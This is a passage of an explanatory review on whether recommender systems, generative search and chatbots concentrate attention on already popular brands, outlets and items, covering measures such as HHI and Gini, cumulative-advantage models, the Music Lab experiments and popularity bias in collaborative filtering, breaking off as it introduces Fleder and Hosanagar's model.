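# Whether AI intermediaries favour incumbents and narrow what people see

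## What counts as an AI intermediary, an incumbent and a loss of diversity

An AI intermediary selects what each person sees from the things they could read, watch, buy or cite. The most familiar kind is the recommender system on shopping, video and music sites. More recently, systems built on large language models have taken on a similar role in web search and everyday advice. Someone shopping for running shoes used to get ten links from a search engine, but may now get a single chatbot answer that names three brands. Researchers study whether these systems increase the attention that already popular things get, and whether this narrows the range of what people see, say and record.

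AI answers usually name only a few brands or sources. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 language models to recommend brands in 42 categories, and the median list had four names. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) counted the sources attached to answers about shopping, insurance and travel. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.6 sources and Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 5.3. Perplexity's Sonar averaged 9.0, but it lists every result it retrieves.

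AI intermediaries already have a large audience, at least for search. Google said that AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, 2026). Its Gemini chatbot has passed one billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). But the Reuters Institute describes the share of people who get news from chatbots as small, though growing.

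An incumbent is an item, brand, outlet, author or view that already has a large share of attention. Researchers measure that share in different ways, so a brand can count as an incumbent by one measure but not by another. Monaco and colleagues, who ran their audit in Italy, used the number of Google searches there for a brand's name. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) used advertising spending and "salience", the brand tracker BrandZ's score for how readily a brand comes to mind.

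### Recommenders, generative search, chatbots and agents

A recommender system scores every item for each user and shows the items with the highest scores. The user picks some of them, and those picks are used in the next round of training. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) call this cycle a feedback loop, since the output of the trained system influences later choices.

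A generative search engine, such as Google's AI Mode, returns a written answer with a few cited sources instead of a list of links. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a Gemini model splits one question into many related searches and then writes a single response with supporting links. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). A chatbot holds a conversation and may or may not search the web before it replies. An agent carries out the task itself, for instance by comparing flights and booking one, so the person may never see the options it did not choose.

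Generative search engines, chatbots and most current agents run on a language model, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to improve those predictions. Its parametric memory is what it retains and can state without searching. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers so that it responds to questions instead of simply continuing the text. Next, in preference tuning, a person or another model compares answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, one of the open models that Parikh examined. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. A developer can also connect the model to a search engine. The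 model writes queries, composes an answer from the text of the pages the engine returns, and cites some of them. A model with a search tool does not always use it. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, GPT-5.5 searched in 98% of the calls where it could, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 44%.

### Concentration, amplification and harm

People who complain that AI "favours the big names" may mean that a few names get most of the attention (concentration), that attention is more concentrated than it would be without the intermediary (amplification), or that somebody is worse off as a result (harm). Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers often move from one to the next without providing it.

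All of them come up in British news. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and analysed more than 2,500 links (*Revealed*, 2026). On average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand (Tobitt, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, 2026). This is evidence of concentration, but the test was small and the tools' personalisation was switched off.

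Amplification is harder to establish. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen compared the think tank's figures with British data from 2017 and found the AI tools far more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, search, social media, television or print. He also pointed out that the two sets of data are not directly comparable, because the 2017 figures for online news come mostly from tracking what people did, while the 2026 figures come from researchers typing prompts. The comparison makes amplification plausible, but some of the gap could come from the difference in method.

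Whether favouring incumbents is harmful depends on whose interests are considered. IPPR worries about narrower perspectives for readers and lost income for publishers. For consumer brands, Monaco and colleagues note that established names are often associated with trust, quality control and satisfied customers, so an assistant that recommends them may be doing what the average buyer wants. A good small producer still loses sales, and a buyer with unusual needs may get poor advice. There are also two worries about effects over time. Attention now may raise the chance of attention later (cumulative advantage), and narrower exposure may distort value learning, the attempt to infer what people want or think right from their choices, words or feedback.

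Heavy concentration also does not guarantee that the largest incumbent gets the biggest share. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers in the think tank's test, while the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, appeared in none. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and the BBC has tried to block AI companies from its content. Parikh found something similar with running shoe brands. The models most often said Nike when asked to name a brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. If every model sends shoppers to Brooks, attention becomes concentrated on a brand that is not the market leader. It therefore matters whether a finding concerns how unequal the shares are or who holds the biggest one.

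### Amplified compared with what?

Measuring amplification means comparing two situations, but researchers usually observe only one. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) define amplification as a change in what people see under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. They list a chronological feed, a random selection and an earlier version of the same recommender as possible baselines, and argue that none is neutral. For generative search and chatbots, the baseline can also be a list of links or brands' actual market shares.

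The cleanest example comes from Twitter, now X. When the company introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a feed that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with users of the ranked feed. For any set of posts, their amplification ratio is in effect

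$$A = \frac{\text{fraction of ranked-feed users who saw the posts}}{\text{fraction of chronological-feed users who saw the posts}} - 1$$

A ratio of 0% means that posts had equal reach in the ranked and chronological feeds, and 100% means that the ranked feed doubled their reach. In Canada, posts by Liberal legislators had a ratio of 43% and posts by Conservatives 167%. The ranking therefore favoured the Liberals compared with a chronological feed, but not compared with the Conservatives. Users in the control group still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared, so Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the effect.

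A chronological baseline is of little use elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* observes that nobody could navigate every new song on Spotify in order of upload. A chronological feed is also biased towards accounts that post often.

A baseline can also contain the bias that the researcher is looking for. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulated this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). Their 100 simulated accounts had interests drawn from the same distribution, but the ranking boosted some accounts for no good reason. Users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, they compared the ranked feed with a chronological one and measured no amplification, however large the boost, as long as it had stayed constant. The boosted accounts had already gained extra followers, so the chronological feed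 was full of them too. When the earlier ranking had been unbiased, a large boost gave those accounts about four times as many impressions as the chronological feed did. The same problem presumably affects a comparison between an AI answer and a list of links, because the search engine's ranking has a history of favouring popular sites.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared generative search with ordinary Google results. Of the sites in the ordinary results, 89% were among the million most popular on the web, against 81% to 86% for the generative engines. This suggests that generative search draws more on less popular sites, though it leaves open how much the very biggest sites get. Ordinary search had itself seemed to spread traffic more widely when the baseline was direct visits. Nielsen and Fletcher (2022),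 in *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals*, used British tracking data and found that news visits through search, social media and aggregators were much less concentrated than direct visits to news sites.

The natural baseline for brands is their actual market standing. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* reports that many large, established brands received no recommendations at all. For cordless drills, the models favoured DeWalt and Milwaukee and gave little prominence to Black+Decker. This pattern is at least as consistent with a bias towards premium brands as with popularity bias, which is the tendency to show popular items more often than their fit to the user warrants.

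The result also depends on the period measured. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, put left-leaning posts at −21.7% relative to the chronological feed on the first day, but at −6.2% over the first week, which was no longer statistically significant.

### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. With shares $s_i$ in per cent,

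$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index reaches 10,000 when one item has a 100% share. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. That threshold is about competition between firms, so it is only a rough reference point for citations or mentions. Some researchers write shares as fractions, which makes the maximum 1.

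The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every item with every other. If $x_i$ is the attention that item $i$ receives and $\bar{x}$ is the average,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini is 0 when all shares are equal. Suppose a list of links divides clicks among five brands in shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8%. The squared shares are 1,600, 625, 225, 144 and 64, which add up to an HHI of 2,658. For the Gini, the differences between the ten pairs of brands add up to 154. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 308. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, so the Gini is 0.31. If an AI system divides attention among the same brands in shares of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4%, both measures rise, and the AI system has amplified concentration relative to the list of links.

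| Shares (%) | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 40, 25, 15, 12, 8 | 2,658 | 0.31 |
| 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 4,152 | 0.50 |
| 40, 25, 15, 12, 8 and five brands with 0 | 2,658 | 0.65 |
| Three brands with a third each | 3,333 | 0 |

The measures diverge in the last two rows. Adding five brands that nobody mentions leaves the HHI unchanged but more than doubles the Gini. When only three brands remain, with equal shares, the Gini is 0, which indicates perfect equality, even though every other brand has disappeared. A Gini therefore means little unless the reader knows which items the researcher included.

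*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.68 for the web domains that four generative search engines cited in 2,848 responses. Including sites that no engine cited would raise this figure. There is also no baseline, such as a list of links, to compare it with, so it is evidence of concentration but not yet of amplification. Gini formulas also vary. The one used in *Synthetic Sources?* cannot exceed 0.8 for five items, whereas the version in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) is scaled to reach 1.

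### One person's variety and everybody's

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person sees or consumes. Aggregate diversity is how widely everyone's combined consumption is spread across items. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that one can be high without the other being high. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which a system recommends the same very varied set to everyone. Individual diversity is then high, but aggregate diversity is very low.

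Each person's reading can also become more diverse while attention overall becomes more concentrated. If four people each read a different news outlet, each outlet has a quarter of the reading, and the HHI, on the scale to 1, is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If a recommender then suggests a fifth outlet and all four people add it, everybody reads two outlets. But the new outlet has four of the eight readings and the others have one each, so the HHI rises to 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 0.31. The number of outlets with any readers also rises, from four to five. Whether this is a loss depends on what one cares about. The four readers have gained a second source and something in common to talk about, but each original outlet's share of attention has halved.

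Simulations produce the same pattern on a larger scale. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi et al., 2025) used data on Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. As simulated users relied more on recommenders, all but one of the recommenders made individual consumption more varied and collective consumption less varied. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 when shoppers ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. The collective changes were much smaller on Last.fm.

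The individual gain they found appeared when they compared levels of reliance on recommendations, but not when they tracked variety over time. After two simulated years, users who had relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption than users who had relied on them less, clearly so on Last.fm but only mildly on Amazon. Within each run, individual variety fell month after month at every level of reliance, including none. Their individual Gini covers only the items already in a person's history, so a listener who spreads the same number of plays more evenly over the same bands counts as more diverse without having heard anything new.

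## How early popularity grows into lasting dominance

Hit songs, bestselling books and famous papers took most of the attention long before any AI system ranked them. This is partly because some are better than the rest. But an early lead can also grow because people notice and trust what others have already chosen. This cumulative advantage can produce hits even among equally good items.

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how early recognition leads to more recognition in science. When a famous and an obscure scientist did similar work, the famous one tended to get more of the credit, which then made the next grant or publication easier to get. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which whoever has gets more. Herbert Simon had already worked out the mathematics in 1955, in a model of how often words occur in a text. Each word added to the text has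 a small fixed chance of being new. Otherwise it repeats an earlier word, and a word that has occurred ten times is ten times as likely to be repeated as a word that has occurred once. The model produces a few very common words and many rare ones, although no word in it is better than any other. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, applied much the same rule to citations. Under that rule a paper with no citations would never be cited, so Price counted a paper's publication as its first citation.

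### The urn model

Simon's and Price's models keep adding new words or papers. An urn model is simpler because the set of items stays fixed. The urn holds balls of different colours, one colour for each item. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour slightly more likely next time. In a more general version, an item with $n_i$ past choices gets the next one with probability

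$$P_i = \frac{n_i^{\,g}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,g}}$$

The exponent $g$ measures how strongly people respond to popularity. At $g = 0$ they ignore it, and at $g = 1$ their chance of choosing an option is proportional to its popularity, as in the ordinary urn.

Suppose item A has 60 past choices and item B has 40. At $g = 0.5$ the weights are the square roots of these counts, 7.75 and 6.32, and A's chance of being chosen next is 55%. At $g = 1$ it is 60%. At $g = 2$ the weights are 3,600 and 1,600, and A's chance is 69%.

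The long-run outcome depends on whether A's chance of getting the next choice is above or below its current 60% share. If the chance is 55%, A's share drifts down until the two items are level. If it is 69%, A's share grows. By the time that share reaches 69%, A's chance of getting the next choice has risen to 83%. Eventually one item gets practically all the choices, and it is usually the one that led early on, even if it led by luck.

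At $g = 1$, A's expected share stays at 60%, while its actual share fluctuates less and less and settles at a value nobody could have known in advance. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) proves that with two equally good products the final share follows a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1. In the simple urn, the starting counts determine the curve, which shows how much the first few choices matter. If A leads by 3 to 2, B still ends up with the larger share in 31% of possible histories, but if A has the same 60% share from a lead of 60 to 40, B does so in only about 2%.

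Real items also differ in quality. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, multiply each item's weight by its quality, meaning the chance that someone who tries it goes on to buy it, and by the visibility of its place in the list. They prove that if $g$ is below 1 and the order of the list is fixed, the market always settles on the same shares, whatever happened early on. Each final share is proportional to

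$$(\text{quality} \times \text{visibility})^{1/(1-g)}$$

Two equally visible products with qualities of 0.6 and 0.5 split purchases 55 to 45 if people ignore popularity. When popularity influences choices with strength $g = 0.5$, the split is 59 to 41, and at $g = 0.9$ it is 86 to 14. Below $g = 1$, popularity therefore exaggerates a small difference in quality but does not make the outcome random. At $g = 1$, the product with the highest quality times visibility takes the whole market. Above 1, one product still typically takes the whole market, but which product wins depends on early events.

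### The Music Lab

This is hard to test in real markets because each market's history happens only once, so we can't tell whether a hit song was the best or merely lucky. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times in parallel.

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. The bands came from a music-hosting site, and the researchers left out any that had toured widely or whose page had many visitors. A student-radio DJ and a music editor looked through the list and recognised nothing on it. Participants chose a song, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it for free.

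A fifth of the participants were placed in an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in each world also saw how often earlier members of that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and developed separately.

Two experiments used social signals of different strength. In the first, 7,149 participants saw the songs in a grid in random order, and those in the eight worlds also saw each song's download count. In the second, 7,192 participants saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

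Salganik and his co-authors used the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares to measure inequality. For unpredictability they compared the same song across worlds. If $m_{i,j}$ is the share of song $i$ in world $j$, with $S$ songs and $W$ worlds,

$$U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}|}{\binom{W}{2}}$$

This is the average gap between a song's shares in two different worlds. There was only one independent group, so the researchers split it randomly in half, measured the gap between the halves and repeated this 1,000 times. They also used a song's popularity in the independent group to measure its quality, so "quality" here means only what this audience liked when people chose alone.

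Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the averages from both experiments:

| | Gini, independent | Gini, eight worlds | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, eight worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (grid, random order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Experiment 2 (column, ordered by downloads) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

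In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. The unpredictability gap of 1.3 percentage points is more than half the average song's share, which is about 2.1% with 48 songs. Some of the gap is due to chance, since any two groups of 700 people will choose a little differently, and the independent group provides an estimate of how much.

Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market share, because they could become either moderate successes or huge hits. Rank varied most for songs of middling quality.

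Salganik and colleagues expect influence to be much stronger in real markets, where marketing, critics and the media all play a part. They also suspect that having only 48 songs, and letting people take part only once without sharing opinions, weakened the effect. Their supplement notes that the audience went from 36% to 74% female between the experiments, though they doubt that this made much difference. This fits the table, where inequality fell slightly in the independent group but rose sharply in the eight worlds. A more serious problem is that the second experiment changed both the layout and the order of the songs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the counts from the effect of being at the top of the list.

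A winner that cannot be predicted at the start may become predictable soon after. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reanalysed the Music Lab data to look for early signs of the eventual winner, with considerable though imperfect success. This fits the urn model, in which a lead becomes much safer as choices accumulate.

### False popularity and self-correction

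Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity can become real in an experiment with 12,207 participants. They swapped songs' download counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits and hits appeared to be unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The deception also made popularity match appeal less closely across the market and led people to download fewer songs.

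*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a field experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which suggests that people resist some false signals more than others. The researchers randomly gave each of more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site an initial up-vote, an initial down-vote or no vote. An initial up-vote led to more up-votes. An initial down-vote led to more down-votes, but also to even more up-votes from users who seemed to be correcting it, so the net effect was close to zero.

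Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that crowds usually recover from a bad start. As in the urn model, an inferior option can hold its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on its merits, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of the second group choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%. Then 45% of the third group choose A, and the better option eventually takes over.

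Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that in each one the crowd could move towards the better option. One was Solomon Asch's study from the 1950s, in which people said which of three lines matched a fourth. They gave the wrong answer 37% of the time after everyone else in the room had given it, but only 9% of the time if one other person had answered correctly. A rate of 37% is far too low for the error to sustain itself in a growing crowd, although textbooks cite the study as proof of conformity. Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment with much longer sequences of choices, and the better option won every trial.

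Researchers disagree about whether the Music Lab would also have corrected itself given more time. Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would have changed little, since both of their measures had levelled off. Van de Rijt thinks the correction was still under way when the trials ended. Krumme and colleagues used a simulation to extend the second experiment from 2,500 listens per world to 100,000. Unpredictability fell from 0.012 to 0.008, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, which suggests that the better songs were getting a larger share of listens. But the simulated market also became more concentrated, with its Gini coefficient rising from 0.52 to 0.69.

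Borghesi and Bouchaud, in *Of Songs and Men*, use a different model and reach a less definite answer. Luck cancels out completely in a large enough crowd when imitation is weak, but once imitation passes a critical threshold, luck still has an influence however large the crowd. They estimate that the second Music Lab experiment was very close to that threshold.

Self-correction also requires that people can find the unpopular options. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes cases where limited shelf space or media attention hides them. This exclusion matters for AI intermediaries because recommenders both produce popularity signals and determine which options appear at all.

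### What people try and what they keep

Social influence could work by getting people to try popular songs, or by making them like those songs more once they have heard them. Krumme and colleagues argue that only the first happened in the Music Lab. In their model a listener first picks a song to try, with probability

$$P(\text{try } i) = \frac{v_i(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_j v_j(\alpha A_j + D_j)}$$

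Here $v_i$ is the visibility of the song's position, $A_i$ is the appeal of its name and $D_i$ is its number of downloads so far. The listener then downloads the song with a fixed probability, its quality, regardless of the counts. The constant $\alpha$ determines how many downloads it takes for the counts to outweigh the names. The best-fitting value was 900 for the first experiment and 200 for the second. Each world had about 1,000 downloads in total, so the counts dominated most of the second experiment but matched the influence of the names only near the end of the first.

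The model reproduces the second experiment closely, with a Gini of 0.52 against the observed 0.51, but does less well on the first, with 0.40 against 0.35. The raw totals in the supplement by Salganik and colleagues also support the two-stage account. Seeing download counts changed which songs people played, but hardly changed how often they downloaded the songs they played. People who saw the counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played in the first experiment and 40% in the second, compared with 29% and 39% in the independent group.

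For *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to go through 100 science stories and vote for the interesting ones. Some workers saw how many votes each story already had. Among people who opened a full story, 50% voted for it without vote counts and 66% with them. Hogg and Lerman checked story by story that this increase was not simply because people had opened better stories. When the count shown was above the median, 75% voted for the story they opened.

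The disagreement may arise because Music Lab participants were choosing songs for themselves, whereas the workers were recommending stories to other people. The two-stage account may therefore hold better for downloads and purchases than for likes and votes. If so, liking something is a weaker sign of independent judgement than deciding to keep it.

### Position in the list

Hogg and Lerman also separated the effect of vote counts from that of position. They first showed the stories in random order without counts to estimate each story's appeal and how much attention each position got. A story at the top received about five times as much attention as one in the middle. They then calculated how many votes each story would get from its appeal and position alone, and compared this with the votes it received when people could see the counts.

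Relative to that expectation, stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. The ratio was three for appeal and four for position, so the social signal mattered about half as much as either. The estimate for the highest counts is rough, because only 165 of some 81,000 displays had counts that high. Still, the results suggest that much of the extra inequality in the second Music Lab experiment came from putting popular songs at the top, and that hiding the download counts while keeping the order would have removed only some of it.

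The counts made votes more unequal in this experiment too, but did not measurably worsen the outcome. When the most recently voted story moved to the top, the correlation between votes and appeal was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. People also finished about 20% faster with counts, so following the crowd can be a sensible way for a busy reader to save effort.

### Local trends and a null result

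In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. On their website, 549 people in 16 separate worlds voted for the animals they liked. In half of the worlds, popular animals appeared larger and with their vote counts. Popularity was more unequal in these worlds, with a Gini coefficient about 0.08 above the baseline of about 0.62, and the outcomes were less predictable.

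But the animals that received votes were more varied in the worlds where people could see what others had chosen, judging by ten traits that volunteers had recorded, such as whether an animal had eyes, fur or scales. In most worlds without that information, voters favoured the same kind of animal, with a head, eyes and a nose. In several of the worlds with social influence, they favoured underwater creatures with none of these features. A few unusual early votes can make a kind of animal popular that people voting independently would not have chosen.

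The evidence for greater variety is weaker than the evidence for inequality. Epstein and colleagues had planned for at least 1,000 participants but stopped early, and when they included both page layouts, the differences between worlds were clear on only one of their three measures. The finding also depends on having many separate worlds. Luck produces different hits in different towns if each town has its own chart, but if everybody uses the same chart, there is only one set of hits.

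Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Antenore and colleagues that used only ten songs and found no evidence of social influence. Participants could listen to every song, so they did not need other people's choices as a guide. This fits the two-stage account, in which influence mainly determines what people try. However, the participants were also supervised in a computer laboratory, and were probably paying closer attention than someone browsing at home. The short list plausibly explains the null result, but the study cannot rule out the setting as the cause.

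### Ranking by quality

The second Music Lab experiment listed the most downloaded songs first, which gave early luck a second way to influence the result. In *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues simulated a similar market 400 times, with 50 songs and 20,000 listens each time. Ranking by downloads did not reliably find the best songs. Other rankings that also used an estimate of quality did better. A site can estimate quality by recording how often people download a song after playing it.

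Van Hentenryck and colleagues studied the simplest of these, which ranks products from highest to lowest quality. People still see how often others have bought each product, and respond in proportion ($g = 1$). They prove that the best product's market share approaches 100% with probability 1. In their simulations based on the Music Lab, the best song always received the most downloads, and its total varied little from run to run. This held even when the best songs had the least appealing names.

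This happens because purchases grow in a similar way to compound interest. At $g = 1$, each product gains purchases in proportion to those it already has, multiplied by its quality and visibility. The best product therefore has the highest growth rate, and even a small difference in rates eventually produces a large gap. Suppose a rival has five-sixths of the best product's quality times visibility, and both start with one purchase. Leaving luck aside, the rival has about 316 purchases when the best product has 1,000, a 24% share. When the best product reaches a million, the rival has about 100,000, or 9%. The rival's purchases keep growing, but its share shrinks towards zero, which can take a very long time.

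Concentration and error are therefore different problems. Ranking by quality keeps luck from determining the winner, but the market becomes as concentrated as possible. A worse product can also win in a predictable market. With any fixed order and $g = 1$, the product with the highest quality times visibility wins. If a site always puts a song of quality 0.5 in a position with visibility 0.8, and a song of quality 0.8 in a position with visibility 0.4, the worse song wins every time, by 0.40 to 0.32.

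Even when the best product wins, it may suit only some of the audience. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same chance of liking a given product, and Van Hentenryck and colleagues leave markets with varied tastes for later work. If 60% of listeners want folk and 40% want metal, a chart that contains only the best folk song matches the majority's taste but offers nothing to the metal fans.

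## How recommender systems learn to favour popular items

Many personalised recommenders show popular items even more often than people's past choices would justify, although they should be able to solve the problem of the folk and metal fans by showing each group its own kind of music. This happens partly because of how recommenders estimate what people like, and partly because companies retrain them on choices the recommendations have already influenced.

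### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering recommends items that people with similar past choices liked. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, describe the starting point as a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Cells hold users' ratings of items, but typically only 1 to 5% are filled. The system predicts the missing ratings.

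Early systems looked for users with similar tastes, called neighbours. If two people liked the same eight films and one of them also liked a ninth, the system recommended the ninth to the other. A later method, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. To predict a score, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adds the results. For example, a user with the numbers 0.9 and 0.1 and a film with 0.8 and 0.3 get a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings as closely as possible. The numbers have no meaning assigned in advance, though one of them may end up tracking something recognisable, such as how much a person likes folk music.

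Many sites have few ratings and rely on clicks, plays or purchases instead. The table then has a 1 where someone chose an item and a 0 everywhere else. A 0 can mean that the person disliked the item or never came across it, and for an obscure item the second is much more likely.

The method needs no description of the items, so it is easy to apply to songs, shoes or news. But it has no data to use when an item is new, which is called the cold-start problem. Content-based filtering is less affected because it compares items' attributes, such as genre or author. Many services combine the two methods.

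### Why an item with little data loses

Suppose a system scores items by the share of users who liked them. A song with one listener who liked it would score 100% and go straight to the top. To avoid this, designers commonly pull scores based on little data towards an average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the system starts from an assumed approval rate of 50% and gives that assumption the weight of 40 observations, the score is

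$$\text{score} = \frac{0.5 \times 40 + \text{likes}}{40 + \text{users}}$$

If a recommender system adds 20 likes and 20 dislikes to every item before calculating its share of likes, a newcomer that 9 out of 10 users liked scores 29/50 = 0.58. An incumbent that 7,000 out of 10,000 users liked scores 7,020/10,040 = 0.70, so the system shows the incumbent.

This caution is reasonable, since the ten users might be friends of the band. If 90% of people really do like the newcomer, it needs about 40 users to catch up, because 36 likes from 40 users give a score of 56/80 = 0.70. That is only 30 more users than it has now, but it can't get them unless somebody shows it to them. Matrix factorisation usually includes a similar penalty, which keeps an item's numbers close to zero until there is enough data to justify larger ones.

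Popular items also gain from the way the embeddings compress the table. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained a matrix factorisation model on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions but filled over 99.7% of the recommendation slots. The top 0.6% filled more than 63% of the slots.

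In a small example, ten listeners have all played the same hit. Six have also played a folk song, and the other four a metal song. If the model has only one number per song, the best fit gives the hit 1, the folk song 0.65 and the metal song 0.35. Every listener's scores are then a multiple of these three numbers, so the model ranks folk above metal even for the metal fans. With two numbers per song, it can reproduce everyone's choices exactly. Real models use many more numbers per song, but they also have to represent many more tastes.

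Lin and colleagues found this effect in three types of model and three datasets. They split each model's table of predicted scores into patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. The largest pattern was almost identical to the items' popularity, with a similarity above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Shorter embeddings made this pattern more dominant and led to more recommendations of popular items. Models also learn the popularity pattern before the finer differences in taste, so stopping training early leaves them especially biased towards popular items.

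Some of the gap between 86.3% and 99.7% would probably remain even if the model's estimates of everyone's tastes were perfect. If a listener has a 60% chance of choosing song A next and a 40% chance of choosing song B, a system that ranks songs by probability and has one slot to fill will show A every time.

### The retraining loop

The bias described so far comes from training a model once, but companies then retrain their models on new data, which the old recommendations helped to produce. Suppose the site shows the incumbent from the earlier example to another 1,000 people and 700 of them like it. The log now has 7,700 likes from 11,000 users, and after retraining the incumbent still scores 0.70. The newcomer still has nine likes from ten users and a score of 0.58, so the system recommends the incumbent again and collects no new data on the newcomer. If the site scored items by clicks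 instead of by the share of people who liked them, the incumbent's lead would also grow with each retraining.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how biases build up over repeated rounds of this process. Popular items become more dominant, obscure ones stay obscure, and user groups that the system serves badly get steadily worse recommendations. Participants in the Music Lab could see all 48 songs, whereas a recommender may never show an unpopular item.

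It is less clear how much the loop adds to the existing bias. Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which consumers either searched through products at random or first received a personalised recommendation. Recommendations made the market considerably more concentrated and turned some products into superstars. They then compared a system trained on ratings of randomly chosen items with one trained on ratings of items it had itself recommended. The second system produced more concentration, but the extra effect was secondary, so most of the increase did not depend on the loop.

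The simulation's baseline of random search probably makes the overall increase look large, because random search spreads attention more evenly than a market with advertising and bestseller lists. The recommendations also raised the simulation's measure of consumer welfare by up to 6%, since consumers spent less time searching and found products that suited them better, but sellers raised prices by up to 16%.

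### Fleder and Hosanagar's model

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) introduced the idea that recommenders can broaden what each person buys while narrowing what people buy as a group. At the time, many people expected recommenders to shift sales from hits to niche products.

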